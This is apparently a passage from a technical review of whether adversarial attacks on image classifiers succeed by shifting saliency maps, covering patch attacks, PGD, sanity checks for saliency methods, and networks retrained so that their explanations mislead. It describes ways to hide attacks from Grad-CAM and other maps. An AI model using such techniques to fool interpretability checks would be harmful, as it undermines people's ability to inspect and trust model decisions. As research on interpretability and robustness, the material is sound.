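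When an attack made the network classify a picture of a monkey as a fish while keeping the monkey saliency map nearly intact, it disturbed the fish map more than an ordinary PGD attack did. Including the maps of all ten CIFAR-10 classes, however, lowered the average change to 1.79, presumably because altering most of them did little to help the attack.

Boopathy and colleagues also compared the discrepancy with its theoretical lower bound. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the median discrepancy was 4.36 and the median bound was 3.54. This gap comes only from the wrong class's lead after the attack and from cells that lose evidence on the wrong class's map or gain it on the true class's map. Moving evidence from one cell to another always involves such a loss or gain. For example, moving 1 unit of evidence for "cat" from the ship to an empty corner adds 1 to the discrepancy without changing the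 cat's logit. The small gap therefore suggests that evidence did not move much within a map. But an attack could add evidence for "cat" in the corner without removing any from the ship, and that would not widen the gap.

### Conflict without diversion

The theorem and the experiment do support a kind of conflict. An attack has to strengthen the wrong class's evidence, weaken the true class's, or both, and at least one of the two maps must show it. Neither result requires the evidence to be in a different place, as another example with four cells shows. Two attacks on the same picture of a ship change the CAM maps as follows:

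| | Clean image | Attack that rescales the maps | Attack on the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship map | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 6, 2, 1, 1 |
| Cat map | 2.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | 4.2, 1.4, 0.7, 0.7 | 2.4, 0.8, 0.4, 8.4 |
| Ship logit | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Cat logit | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Discrepancy | | 4 | 4 |

The margin on the clean image is 6, so any successful attack must have a discrepancy of at least 3. Both attacks have a discrepancy of 4 and change the answer to "cat", with a lead of 2.

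The rescaling attack halves every cell of the ship map and multiplies every cell of the cat map by 1.75. Dividing each map by its total gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 for all four maps. Pictures that scale each map to its own brightest cell would also look the same before and after the attack. This could happen if the network's ship and cat features responded to the same parts of the hull, and the attack weakened the ship features and strengthened the cat features. This would be naive fooling, because the network's answer would change but its attention would stay in the same place.

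The corner attack matches what the hypothesis describes. It leaves the ship map unchanged but raises the last cell's share of the evidence for "cat" from 10 to 70 per cent.

Subtracting the ship map from the cat map before and after each attack distinguishes the two attacks. The rescaling attack changes this difference by 4.8, 1.6, 0.8 and 0.8, so 60 per cent of the change is in the first cell, where the evidence for both classes was already strongest. The corner attack changes only the fourth cell, by 8. The hypothesis predicts that real attacks resemble the corner attack, but measuring the discrepancy can't test this, because it is 4 for both attacks.

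## Whether an attack has to move attention to succeed

The rescaling attack in the last example changed the classification from ship to cat without moving the evidence for either class. But that example was a calculation on four invented cells, and real attacks may work differently. Several groups have measured how far real attacks move saliency maps, though none set out to test the conflicting saliency hypothesis. Some have also built attacks that succeed while the map stays in place, or perturbations that move the map while the network still classifies the image correctly.

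### What each part of a perturbation does

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, divided attacked images into blocks of 13 by 13 pixels. They removed the perturbation from one block at a time and recorded how the logits changed. For a block $B$ that carries the part $\delta_B$ of the perturbation, with true class $t$ and wrong class $c$, they computed

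$$d_t = S_t(x' - \delta_B) - S_t(x') \qquad\qquad d_c = S_c(x') - S_c(x' - \delta_B)$$

The first number, $d_t$, is how much the block suppresses the true class, and the second, $d_c$, is how much it promotes the wrong one. Xu and colleagues replaced negative values with a small positive number and calculated $\log_2(d_c/d_t)$. A block mainly promotes the wrong class if the result is above 1, mainly suppresses the true class if it is below −1, and does both if it is in between. For example, if cleaning one block of an attacked ship picture raises the ship logit by 0.1 and lowers the cat logit by 0.4, the result is $\log_2(0.4/0.1) = 2$, so that block mainly promotes "cat".

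They then compared the blocks with CAM maps of both classes, before and after the attack. In their examples, the suppressing blocks tend to lie where the true-class map of the clean image is bright, and the promoting blocks where the wrong-class map of the attacked image is bright. When an attack changed the predicted label from Japanese spaniel to bullfrog, for instance, the suppressing blocks were on the dog's face and the promoting blocks were on the region the bullfrog map highlighted.

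Whether those two regions are in different places depends on the picture and the wrong class. In one picture containing a hamster and a cup, the attack suppressed evidence on the hamster and promoted evidence on the cup, which resembles diversion. In pictures of bald eagles that an attack made the network classify as hens, changes to the same blocks on the eagle both suppressed evidence for the eagle and promoted evidence for the hen, which is closer to naive fooling. It seems that an attack uses whatever part of the picture best suits the wrong class, and a bald eagle is already a good place to find evidence for a hen. Xu and colleagues show these patterns in individual images but don't count how often each occurs.

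Their statistics answer a different question. They made 5,000 adversarial examples from ImageNet photographs, using four attacks and two networks, and measured how much of each perturbation fell on the brightest 30 per cent of a map:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\lVert B \circ \delta \rVert_2}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}$$

Here $B$ is 1 inside the bright region and 0 outside it. A perturbation entirely inside the region scores 1. One spread evenly over the whole image scores $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$, because the norm is the square root of a sum of squares, so a score of about a half means the perturbation is no more concentrated inside the region than outside it. The highest scores came from an attack that concentrates its changes in a few areas, and the lowest from a repeated version of FGSM, which changes nearly every pixel. These scores measure where the perturbation lies, and attention could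 move or stay put whether the score is high or low.

Another result from Xu and colleagues bears on the linear account. One attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, changed nearly all of the roughly 268,000 numbers in an image. When they confined it to the image blocks to which a ResNet was most sensitive, it changed only about 21,000 numbers, or 8 per cent. It still succeeded every time, and the length of the perturbation (the square root of its summed squares) rose only from 0.697 to 0.727. In the earlier linear example, where all weights had the same size, confining the attack to 8 per cent of the inputs would have made the perturbation about 3.6 times as long. Real networks are evidently much more sensitive to some parts of an image than to others. This is consistent with diversion, but a linear classifier with very unequal weights would behave the same way.

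They also tried confining an attack to the region that supports the true class. When the goal was to get a picture of a flatworm classified as a knot, this required much larger changes, up to 1.2 per block instead of 0.25, apparently because the best evidence for "knot" was outside that region.

### How far the maps shift

In *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022) measured how much attacks changed Grad-CAM maps across a whole face recognition test set. They trained five networks to recognise 50 people, made FGSM perturbations using one of them, a ResNet-50, and applied these perturbations to all five. For every photograph, they compared the maps before and after the attack, using a measure of structural difference that runs from 0 for identical maps to 1. The table gives the average difference for the weakest attack ($\varepsilon =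 0.01$) and the strongest ($\varepsilon = 0.1$).

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, weakest attack | Map difference, weakest attack | Accuracy, strongest attack | Map difference, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 91.9% | 91.6% | 0.099 | 89.9% | 0.127 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.5% | 91.9% | 0.128 | 70.6% | 0.292 |
| ResNet-101 | 90.9% | 92.2% | 0.085 | 61.8% | 0.262 |
| Inception v3 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 0.161 | 25.3% | 0.296 |
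| Xception | 92.6% | 92.6% | 0.162 | 56.4% | 0.280 |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that networks fail because the region involved in the decision shifts. The maps do change more as attacks get stronger and accuracy falls. But on average, the weakest attack changed the maps half as much as the strongest one (a difference of 0.127 against 0.251), while accuracy hardly fell. With preprocessed photographs, accuracy dropped by at most about two percentage points at this strength. The maps therefore changed even under what were in effect failed attacks, which the 2021 test of the hypothesis lacked.

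The size of the shift also doesn't reliably predict how much an attack reduces accuracy. Under the strongest attack, the maps of ResNet-50 and Inception v3 changed by nearly the same amount, yet ResNet-50 still recognised 71 per cent of the faces and Inception v3 only 25 per cent. Chakraborty and colleagues take this to mean that deeper networks are more robust to a given shift. The shift could equally be a side effect of perturbing the image, with something else determining whether the answer changes. Their measure can't distinguish a region that moves from one that spreads or shrinks, and they don't say which class their maps are for.

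Maps can also look much the same after a successful attack. In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) give one example, a red-winged blackbird that a network misclassified after an attack. They say the maps of the clean and attacked images "look quite similar", and use this to argue for a different kind of explanation, in which a model predicts attributes such as wing colour from the attacked network's features. For the blackbird, the value for "orange wing" fell and the value for "red head" rose, consistent with the wrong answer, a red-faced cormorant. In another example, the network misclassified a painted bunting as a herring gull, and the predicted attributes changed from a red belly and blue head to a white belly and white head.

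The bunting example illustrates naive fooling well, because the attributes describe the same parts of the bird before and after the attack and only the colours differ. But it isn't independent evidence. The attribute model takes its input from the network under attack, so its attributes would tend to follow the wrong class however the attack worked.

### Patches that Grad-CAM does not highlight

An attack may not need a shift in attention to succeed, even if one usually accompanies it. The most direct test is to prevent the shift and see whether the attack still works. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) did this with adversarial patches in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*. Their patch covered 8.2 per cent of the image and usually sat in the top left corner, away from the main object. Nothing outside the patch changed, so the patch had to be the cause of any new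 answer.

Their main measure was the energy ratio, which is the share of a Grad-CAM map's total brightness that falls on the patch:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{patch}} L_c(i)}{\sum_{i} L_c(i)}$$

Here $c$ is the wrong class that the attacker chose at random. The ratio is 1 if the map highlights only the patch and 0.082 if the map is uniformly bright. In the four-cell example, with the patch in the last cell, a cat map of 1, 1, 1, 3 would have a ratio of 0.5.

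Subramanya and colleagues compared ordinary patches with patches they had also optimised to stay dark on this map. They used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for VGG-19 and 5,000 of them for ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. The fourth network, GAIN, is a version of VGG-19 trained partly on object outlines to make its Grad-CAM maps more accurate.

| Network | Ordinary patch: energy on patch | Ordinary patch: reached chosen class | Concealed patch: energy on patch | Concealed patch: reached chosen class |
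|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 76.26% | 99.98% | 6.80% | 77.88% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 100.0% | 8.2% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 99.9% | 5.3% | 93.6% |
| GAIN | 37.90% | 94.34% | 3.2% | 94.70% |

With the ordinary patches, most of the map's brightness is in a corner that holds no object, as the diversion account predicts. The concealed patches are no brighter on the map than an average part of the image, yet they still usually produce the chosen answer.

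Concealing the patch made the attack on VGG-19 less reliable, so an attack might work better when the saliency map highlights the patch. The network kept its original prediction on only about 3 per cent of images, though, so most of the patches that missed the chosen class still caused another error. When the attack aimed for any wrong answer, the concealed patch changed the prediction on 99.95 per cent of images, with only 2.61 per cent of the map's energy on the patch. On GAIN, concealment did not make the attack less reliable.

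A patch can succeed while holding almost none of the Grad-CAM map's energy, even if nobody optimised it to avoid the map. Subramanya and colleagues made one ordinary patch for each of 20 classes, meant to work on any photograph. The "TV" patch held 98.2 per cent of the map's energy. The "bus" patch held 0.0 per cent but still made the network classify 92.6 per cent of images as buses, and the "plant" patch held 1.1 per cent and succeeded on 98.7 per cent of images.

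The patch's position in an empty corner matters to the argument because a patch there can't cause an error by hiding the object, as something placed over the object could. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, placed thin single-coloured strokes on photographs, set to cover about 1 per cent of the area. With up to 10,000 rounds of trial and error, the strokes changed the answers of three networks on 93 to 100 per cent of images, but produced a class chosen in advance on only 32 to 72 per cent. A stroke across a ship might draw the network's attention or might disrupt the outline of the hull, and the success rates don't distinguish between these effects.

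Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, approached the same question with patches that people can hardly see. In their study, 28 participants picked out the altered image only 4.2 per cent of the time. The patches covered 14 per cent of each photograph and made networks classify more than 99 per cent of ImageNet images as "toaster". To test whether the older idea that patches work by being salient held for these patches too, they checked whether the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the patch. It lay outside in 53.70 per cent of cases on a ResNet-50, 81.30 per cent on a large Swin Transformer, and 72 and 73 per cent on two other networks.

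These figures need a baseline before they can count as strong evidence against diversion. A random point would fall outside a patch of this size 86 per cent of the time, so the brightest point was inside the patch more often than chance in all four networks. But Dutta and Zhang had chosen each patch's position partly because the clean image's true-class map was bright there, so the brightest point may have been there before the attack. Isolating the patch's effect would require counting how often the clean image's brightest point fell in the same square.

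The interpretation also depends on which class the maps were computed for, which the description of the measurement doesn't specify. If the maps are for "toaster", a peak outside the patch means that the strongest evidence for the wrong answer was outside the patch. If they are for the original class, the same result would be unremarkable, because under the diversion account the evidence for that class should stay where it was.

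### Attacks on the whole image

Subramanya and colleagues also tested PGD, with $\varepsilon$ at 8, on 5,000 images. PGD perturbs the whole image, so they could not measure the energy in a patch and used two other measures instead. This time the maps were for the original class.

Localisation error measures how often the highlighted part of a map doesn't match the object's location. The researcher draws a box around the part of the map above a brightness threshold and compares it with a box a person has drawn around the object. If the two boxes don't overlap enough, the image counts as an error. The error was 66.68 per cent on clean images and 67.74 per cent after PGD, a net difference of about 53 images out of 5,000. This is a crude measure, however, because the box was already wrong for two thirds of the clean images, and for the rest the map can change a good deal without making the box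 wrong.

Histogram intersection is more sensitive. It scales the two maps so that each adds up to 1, takes the smaller of the two values at every position and adds these up:

$$\sum_i \min\big(M(i),\, M'(i)\big)$$

Identical maps have an intersection of 1, and maps that don't overlap have an intersection of 0. If a ship map changes from 4, 1, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 1, 0, scaling each map to sum to 1 gives 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0, so the intersection is about 0.53. The average intersection after PGD was 0.77, so just under a quarter of the map's brightness had moved. An attack also designed to disturb the map lowered the average to 0.64 and raised the localisation error to 76.02 per cent.

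So PGD changed the true class's map but mostly left it on the same region. Kotyan and Vargas had found a badly distorted true-class map in their two images, but the larger sample suggests that such distortion isn't typical, at least on this network and these photographs. This result doesn't count against diversion, since an attack could draw the network's attention elsewhere without removing any of its evidence for "ship". One would need the wrong class's map to see whether new evidence had appeared elsewhere.

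Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, examined saliency maps of whichever class the network predicted for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used four methods: plain gradients; CAM; MASK, which searches for the smallest area whose removal lowers the prediction; and RTS, which trains a second network to draw the map. Plain PGD changed all four kinds of map. On a ResNet-50, the MASK and RTS maps before and after PGD had overlap scores of only 0.21 and 0.29, where 1 means the highlighted regions coincide.

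They then made attacks that also kept the map close to the original. These attacks made the network predict the chosen class on 96 to 100 per cent of images, compared with 100 per cent for plain PGD, and the overlap scores for MASK and RTS rose to 0.65 and 0.93. The result also held for a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, where the average overlap exceeded 0.62 for every method. A doctor could therefore receive the wrong diagnosis with a map that points to the same part of the lesion as before.

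These maps are for the predicted class, so their similarity means that the evidence for "cat" can appear where the evidence for "ship" used to be. The rescaling attack in the invented example showed the same pattern, but here it occurs in a real network, with wrong classes chosen at random.

An attacker can also put the map almost anywhere. Zhang and colleagues picked a wrong class and, separately, a random rectangle or circle for the map to highlight. The network gave the chosen class on 99 to 100 per cent of images. With CAM, the map differed from the chosen shape by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and from the clean image's map by 0.50. They also made attacks in which the network answered with one class while the map resembled that of an ordinary photograph from another, and these succeeded every time. If the map can highlight almost any region while the answer stays wrong,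 an attack does not need to move it in any particular way.

Zhang and colleagues found that plain gradient maps were the hardest of the four to hold in place, probably because the attack relies on the same gradients that the map displays. They also proved that the absolute values of integrated gradients, taken along the line from the clean image to the attacked one, must add up to at least the rise in the wrong class's probability. Like the theorem about two classes, this result sets a minimum for the total change but does not determine where it occurs.

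### Moving the map while the answer stays the same

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that a network's attention can move far without causing errors. If diversion were what makes an attack succeed, such large shifts should cause errors. They searched for small perturbations that changed the saliency map of the predicted class as much as possible without changing the prediction, and tested them on 512 ImageNet photographs with plain gradients, integrated gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT. The maps changed dramatically, but the network's confidence hardly changed. In one photograph, the perturbation shifted the bright region of all three maps from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, and the network still classified the image as a trailer truck.

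The mathematics shows why a map and an answer can come apart. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes a class's logit by about $\delta^T \nabla S$, as before, but it changes the gradient map by about

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes from place to place. Walking around a round hill at constant height gives an everyday picture of this. The walker's height stays the same, but the direction of the steepest slope keeps turning. With two pixels and the score $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1) leaves the score at 1 but turns the gradient from (2, 0) to (0, 2), so the bright pixel on the map changes. The linear classifier is the opposite case, since its answer changed while its gradient maps did not.

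In trained networks, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the score fastest with the direction that changes the saliency map fastest, for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They describe the two as orthogonal (at right angles). In a space of 3,072 dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so this may show only that the two have little to do with each other. Even so, if attacks worked by diverting attention, one would expect the map and the answer to be closely linked.

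They also ran a control that later studies of attacked images mostly left out. Random noise of up to 8 in each pixel value replaced more than 70 per cent of the 1,000 brightest pixels on the average map. The overall shape of the maps changed little, and CIFAR-10 images were less sensitive than larger photographs. Even so, a change in the fine detail of a gradient map is weak evidence about an attack unless it exceeds what noise of the same size would cause.

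These results rule out the loosest form of the hypothesis, in which an attack succeeds once it has disturbed the saliency map enough. They don't rule out the 2021 version, which requires the saliency of a wrong class to dominate, because moving the evidence for "truck" from the truck to a cloud doesn't create evidence for another class. Subramanya and colleagues similarly suggested that the perturbation might have added real truck features to the cloud. In that case, the map correctly highlighted the cloud, and the network's unchanged answer was consistent with the features it detected.

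### Unnecessary or undetected

The concealed attacks could mean either that the network can make the error without its attention being diverted, or that its attention was diverted and the saliency map failed to show it.

Subramanya and colleagues favour the second. The patch was the only thing that changed, so in their view a reliable map has to highlight it, and Grad-CAM didn't. Their check with another method partly supports them. They slid a small black box over images that had fooled GAIN and recorded how much the wrong class's score fell at each position. The concealed patch held 31.59 per cent of the resulting map's energy. That is nearly four times the patch's share of the area and ten times what Grad-CAM assigned to the same kind of patch, so the network still depended heavily on those pixels. They present the figure as a success for concealment because an ordinary patch held 80.44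 per cent.

However, this doesn't establish that the evidence for the wrong class was in the corner. ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 have the final layers that CAM requires, so a Grad-CAM map from their last convolutional layer shows each cell's positive contribution to the class's logit. If only 5 to 8 per cent of that evidence was in the cells over the patch, the rest was in cells that each receive information from a large part of the image, which can include the patch. A patch in the corner could therefore make the cells over a dog respond as if a football were there. The map would be correct about the last layer, although covering the patch would still remove the effect.

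The dispute is partly about what "attention" means. A map over pixels, or a test that covers parts of the image, shows which pixels the network's answer depends on. A map from a late layer shows where the evidence ends up after the network has combined information from many pixels. This difference may explain why Kotyan and Vargas's pixel maps and Grad-CAM maps disagreed about Pixel Attack. It would also fit Vargas and Su's propagation maps, in which a one-pixel change spread over much of the last layer. For the same patch, the hypothesis could be true of the pixels but false of the last layer.

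When a perturbation covers the whole image, there is less reason to think the map is at fault, because no single region is known in advance to be the cause. Subramanya and colleagues accept that hiding such an attack doesn't necessarily prove a map wrong. Zhang and colleagues provide more informative evidence by measuring how well concealment carries over from one method to another. The numbers below are average differences between the clean and attacked maps on a ResNet-50, where 0 means no change.

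| Attack | Plain gradients | CAM | MASK | RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Concealed from plain gradients | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Concealed from CAM | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Concealed from MASK | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Concealed from RTS | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack concealed from one saliency method is poorly concealed from others, and that each method captures only one aspect of what a network does. The MASK row strongly supports this conclusion. Attacks that preserved the MASK map changed the CAM and RTS maps more than plain PGD did, so anyone relying on MASK alone would have missed a large shift.

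The CAM row looks different, because attacks that kept the CAM map in place also changed the other three maps less than plain PGD did. They reduced the change in the RTS map by about 40 per cent. If the attacks had only made the CAM map misleading, there would be no obvious reason for the other maps to change less too. A more natural explanation is that these attacks left the evidence the network used closer to where it had been. They still produced the wrong answer on every image, which is some of the best support so far for the idea that a whole-image attack can succeed while diverting little attention.

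As Boopathy and colleagues objected, such attacks preserve the saliency map of only one class. A more serious limitation is that they are designed to preserve a map, so they show that an attack can succeed without changing it, but ordinary attacks, which lack this constraint, usually do change it.

Ordinary patches do move attention, but both accounts predict this. A patch that contains strong evidence for "toaster" should light up on the toaster map whether it distracts the network or outweighs the banana beside it. The banana's map could help distinguish these possibilities. If it kept its full strength and place with the patch present, the network would have had the right evidence, but evidence from elsewhere would have outweighed it, much as the hypothesis describes. If it faded, the patch would have worked partly by suppressing the banana, as Xu and colleagues' blocks did on the spaniel's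 face. The patch experiments measured only the map for the wrong class or the predicted class, or left the class unspecified.

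## Whether saliency maps can show what a network attends to

Both sides have treated a saliency map as a rough record of which parts of an image the network uses. A third position is that the maps can't settle the dispute, because a map can look sensible without showing what the network uses. For example, when Grad-CAM's brightest point missed Dutta and Zhang's patches, more maps of the same kind couldn't have shown whether the network had used another part of the image or Grad-CAM had marked the wrong part.

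According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Freiesleben and König argue that adversarial examples are an unfair test of saliency maps because they are too unlike the problems people want the maps for. That may be a good defence of the maps in general, but it doesn't help here, because the maps are supposed to explain adversarial examples.

### Randomising the network

If a map shows what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

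In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues drew saliency maps for a trained network, replaced the weights of its top layer with random numbers and drew the maps again. They then randomised the lower layers in turn until no trained weights were left, which took 17 steps in an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet. In a variant, they randomised each layer on its own and kept the others intact.

The second test randomised the data by shuffling the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7. A new network trained on these labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. It did no better than guessing on new images. The test then compared this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

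| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate pieces |
| Integrated gradients | Looks similar, but the signs are scrambled | Looks similar, but the signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | No visible change | Still highlights most of the digit |

Guided backpropagation failed, and Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed. But Grad-CAM's pass is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Its maps from the randomised Inception network scored about as high on structural similarity to the originals as guided backpropagation's did, perhaps because Grad-CAM maps are so coarse and smooth.

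Passing a randomisation test also proves fairly little. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified react to randomisation, but it suggests that random weights may simply make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map can become noisy for that reason even if it was not a good guide before.

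### Why an altered pixel lights up anyway

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that guided backpropagation maps look a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. They explained the resemblance with a tiny network that has one filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. In such a network, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby units are active. Flat areas of the image all have the same pattern of active units, so edges stand out.

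The same thing happens to a single altered pixel. Take one row of grey pixels, all with value 1, and a filter with weights −1, 3, −1. Every unit receives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so every unit is on and every pixel has a gradient of 1. Now raise one pixel to 10. Its own unit receives 28 and stays on, but the units on either side receive 3 − 10 − 1 = −8 and switch off. The gradients around the altered pixel become

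$$1,\; 2,\; -2,\; \mathbf{3},\; -2,\; 2,\; 1$$

and the map now has its peak at the altered pixel. Guided backpropagation gives the same numbers, because the signal that reaches each unit on the way back is positive. This network has learned nothing and has only one output, so there is no rival class that could have distracted it. A bright spot on an altered pixel is therefore weak evidence of diversion unless the spot depends on the class or on whether the attack succeeded.

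### Guided backpropagation as a copy of the image

Nie and colleagues went further and argued that guided backpropagation mostly redraws the picture. Their proof starts with a network that has one layer of random filters, a ReLU and a layer of random weights leading to the logits. For a small patch $y$ of the image, a filter $w$ is active only if $w^Ty$ is positive, meaning that the filter resembles the patch at least slightly. The guided rule also discards negative signals, so every filter that gets through adds a copy of itself to the map with a positive weight. Averaged over many filters, the random differences cancel and the resemblance remains:

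$$\mathbb{E}\left[w\,\mathbf{1}[w^Ty>0]\right] \propto y$$

Each patch of the map therefore looks like the same patch of the image, whichever class the researcher chose. Nie and colleagues estimated that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours would be enough for an accurate copy. With plain gradients, about half the weights are negative, so the copies cancel and leave noise.

Trained filters aren't random, so a trained network redraws only part of the picture. Its early filters respond to edges, so blank patches drop out. Nie and colleagues tested this on a VGG-16 by drawing maps for two randomly chosen classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The two plain gradient maps differed far more than the two guided ones. They also attacked a picture of a panda with FGSM until the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, while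 the guided map stayed almost the same.

Someone who saw only the guided map could take that last result for naive fooling, and someone who saw only the gradient map could take it for a shift of attention. Nie and colleagues attribute the result to the methods, because guided backpropagation reconstructs the image, which still contains the panda.

### What this does to the 2021 test

Kotyan and Vargas used guided backpropagation for all their pixel maps. A method that redraws the image could produce maps similar to theirs for the predicted class, since a Pixel Attack's strongly coloured pixel would appear as a bright dot and PGD's perturbation as faint texture across the image.

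One of their observations doesn't fit this explanation. Under Pixel Attack, the wrong class's map changed but the true class's map hardly did, and a method that ignored the class would have drawn the dot on both. So their maps may well have contained some class information. In VGG-16, the signal for every class passes back through large fully connected layers, and Nie and colleagues found that these layers give nearly the same map whichever unit one starts from. A ResNet goes straight from its averaged feature maps to the logits, so this part of their argument may apply less strongly to it. Randomising the ResNet's weights and redrawing the maps would show how much of the pattern depends on training.

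The Grad-CAM half of the 2021 test is on firmer ground, but its mixed results are also the ones that support the hypothesis least.

### Gu and Tresp's reply

Gu and Tresp disagreed that guided backpropagation carries no information about the class. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2012, a data set whose photographs often contain several labelled objects, drew one map for each object class present, and compared the maps in pairs. When they recorded only whether each pixel was lit or dark, the two maps in every pair agreed almost completely, as Nie and colleagues would expect. But the average brightness of the two maps differed by 0 to 80 per cent of the larger average, a difference that the usual rescaling hides.

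A difference in overall brightness doesn't show where the evidence for each class lies. To find that, Gu and Tresp divided each map by its own total, separately for red, green and blue, and subtracted one class's map from the other's:

$$E_k = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s^k}{|s^k|} - \frac{s^m}{|s^m|}\right)$$

Here $s^k$ and $s^m$ are the guided maps for classes $k$ and $m$, and $|s^k|$ is the sum of the values on the first map. Guided maps are the sharpened maps whose highlighted area moved from a vulture's head to its wings after a successful attack. Every other method tested, including plain gradients, gave maps of the predicted class that looked the same before and after the attack. This result disagrees with Nie and colleagues' gradient maps of the panda.

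The formula can move the sharpened map of the predicted class even when an attack leaves the guided maps unchanged, which matters for the vulture. Suppose the guided map is 6, 3, 1, 0 for "ship" and 3, 6, 1, 0 for "cat", so both are positive in the same three cells. The sharpened maps are 0.3, 0, 0, 0 for ship and 0, 0.3, 0, 0 for cat. If an attack changes the answer from ship to cat but changes neither guided map, the sharpened map of the predicted class must still move from the first cell to the second, because $E_k$ and $E_m$ can never be positive at the same pixel.

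If Gu and Tresp subtracted the same pair of classes before and after the attack, the method itself produced some of the movement from head to wings. The failed attack doesn't control for this because it left the predicted class unchanged. Their other test, in which altering the marked pixels restored the correct answer, avoids this problem because it measures an effect on the network.

Gu and Tresp also chose their method partly by assuming what is in dispute. They reasoned that a network that makes a different decision should produce a different map, and counted unchanged maps as a failure of the older methods. But naive fooling predicts unchanged maps, so rejecting every method that produces them leaves only methods that show attention moving.

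### Recovering the original class

If attacks merely distract a network, covering up the distraction should bring back the right answer. Lim, Lee and Kim, in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, reported something that looks like this. Their method, RelEx, learns a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each input number. It multiplies noisy copies $x_i$ of the image by the mask and adjusts the mask to minimise

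$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log f(m \odot x_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_j m_j \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_i \log\big(1 - f((1-m)\odot x_i)\big)$$

where $f$ is the probability of the class to be explained. The first term rewards a mask that keeps this class recognisable and the second keeps the mask small. The third penalises any evidence for the class that remains outside the mask.

Lim and colleagues used PGD to attack a ResNet-50 on 4,000 ImageNet photographs, with values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.07 to 8. They used each saliency method to make a mask for each attacked image, multiplied the image by its mask and checked whether the network then gave the original class. With RelEx masks, it did so across the whole range. The other methods did much worse even at 0.07, where the perturbation is far too small to see. On a combined score for whether a map identifies the pixels that matter, RelEx scored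 0.94 to 0.97 for $\varepsilon$ up to 1, and no other method exceeded 0.18.

This result is weaker evidence for conflicting saliency than it first appears, because Lim and colleagues optimised each mask for the original class. The evidence for "ship" may have survived the attack, with the network using it again once the mask removed everything else. But a mask with a separate value for every input number, adjusted until the network predicts a chosen class, resembles an adversarial attack in favour of that class.

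One of Lim and colleagues' experiments shows how freely a mask can change the network's prediction. They took 400 CIFAR-10 images of a single class and made masks for each of the ten classes. The network's probability for the chosen class was close to 1 every time, for clean and attacked images alike. They present this as proof that RelEx can isolate the evidence for any class. But if RelEx can find a cat in a clean photograph of a ship, finding the ship in an attacked one does little to show that the attack left the ship's evidence intact. The evidence accounts would also predict recovery, since a mask that darkens pixels removes the perturbation on them.

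Lim and colleagues also measured how similar each method's maps were before and after the attack, and RelEx did no better than the others. Several methods thus produced stable maps that failed to pick out what the network needed to recover the original class. A high similarity score, like those in some studies of how far maps move, doesn't guarantee that the original map was right.

### Retraining a network to change its maps

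Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, left the images alone and changed the network. They took three networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further with two goals, to keep classifying correctly and to produce particular maps:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{map}}$$

In one version, the second term rewarded maps that highlighted the border of the picture, whatever the picture contained. In another, it rewarded networks for swapping two classes' maps. For a picture containing an elephant and a fire engine, the retrained network's elephant map highlighted the fire engine, and vice versa.

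Accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points, or 1 point if the right class only has to be among the network's top five answers. The false maps appeared throughout the 50,000 validation images, and a network trained to produce them under one saliency method often produced them under others. Heo and colleagues also got false maps from Grad-CAM, although it had passed the randomisation tests.

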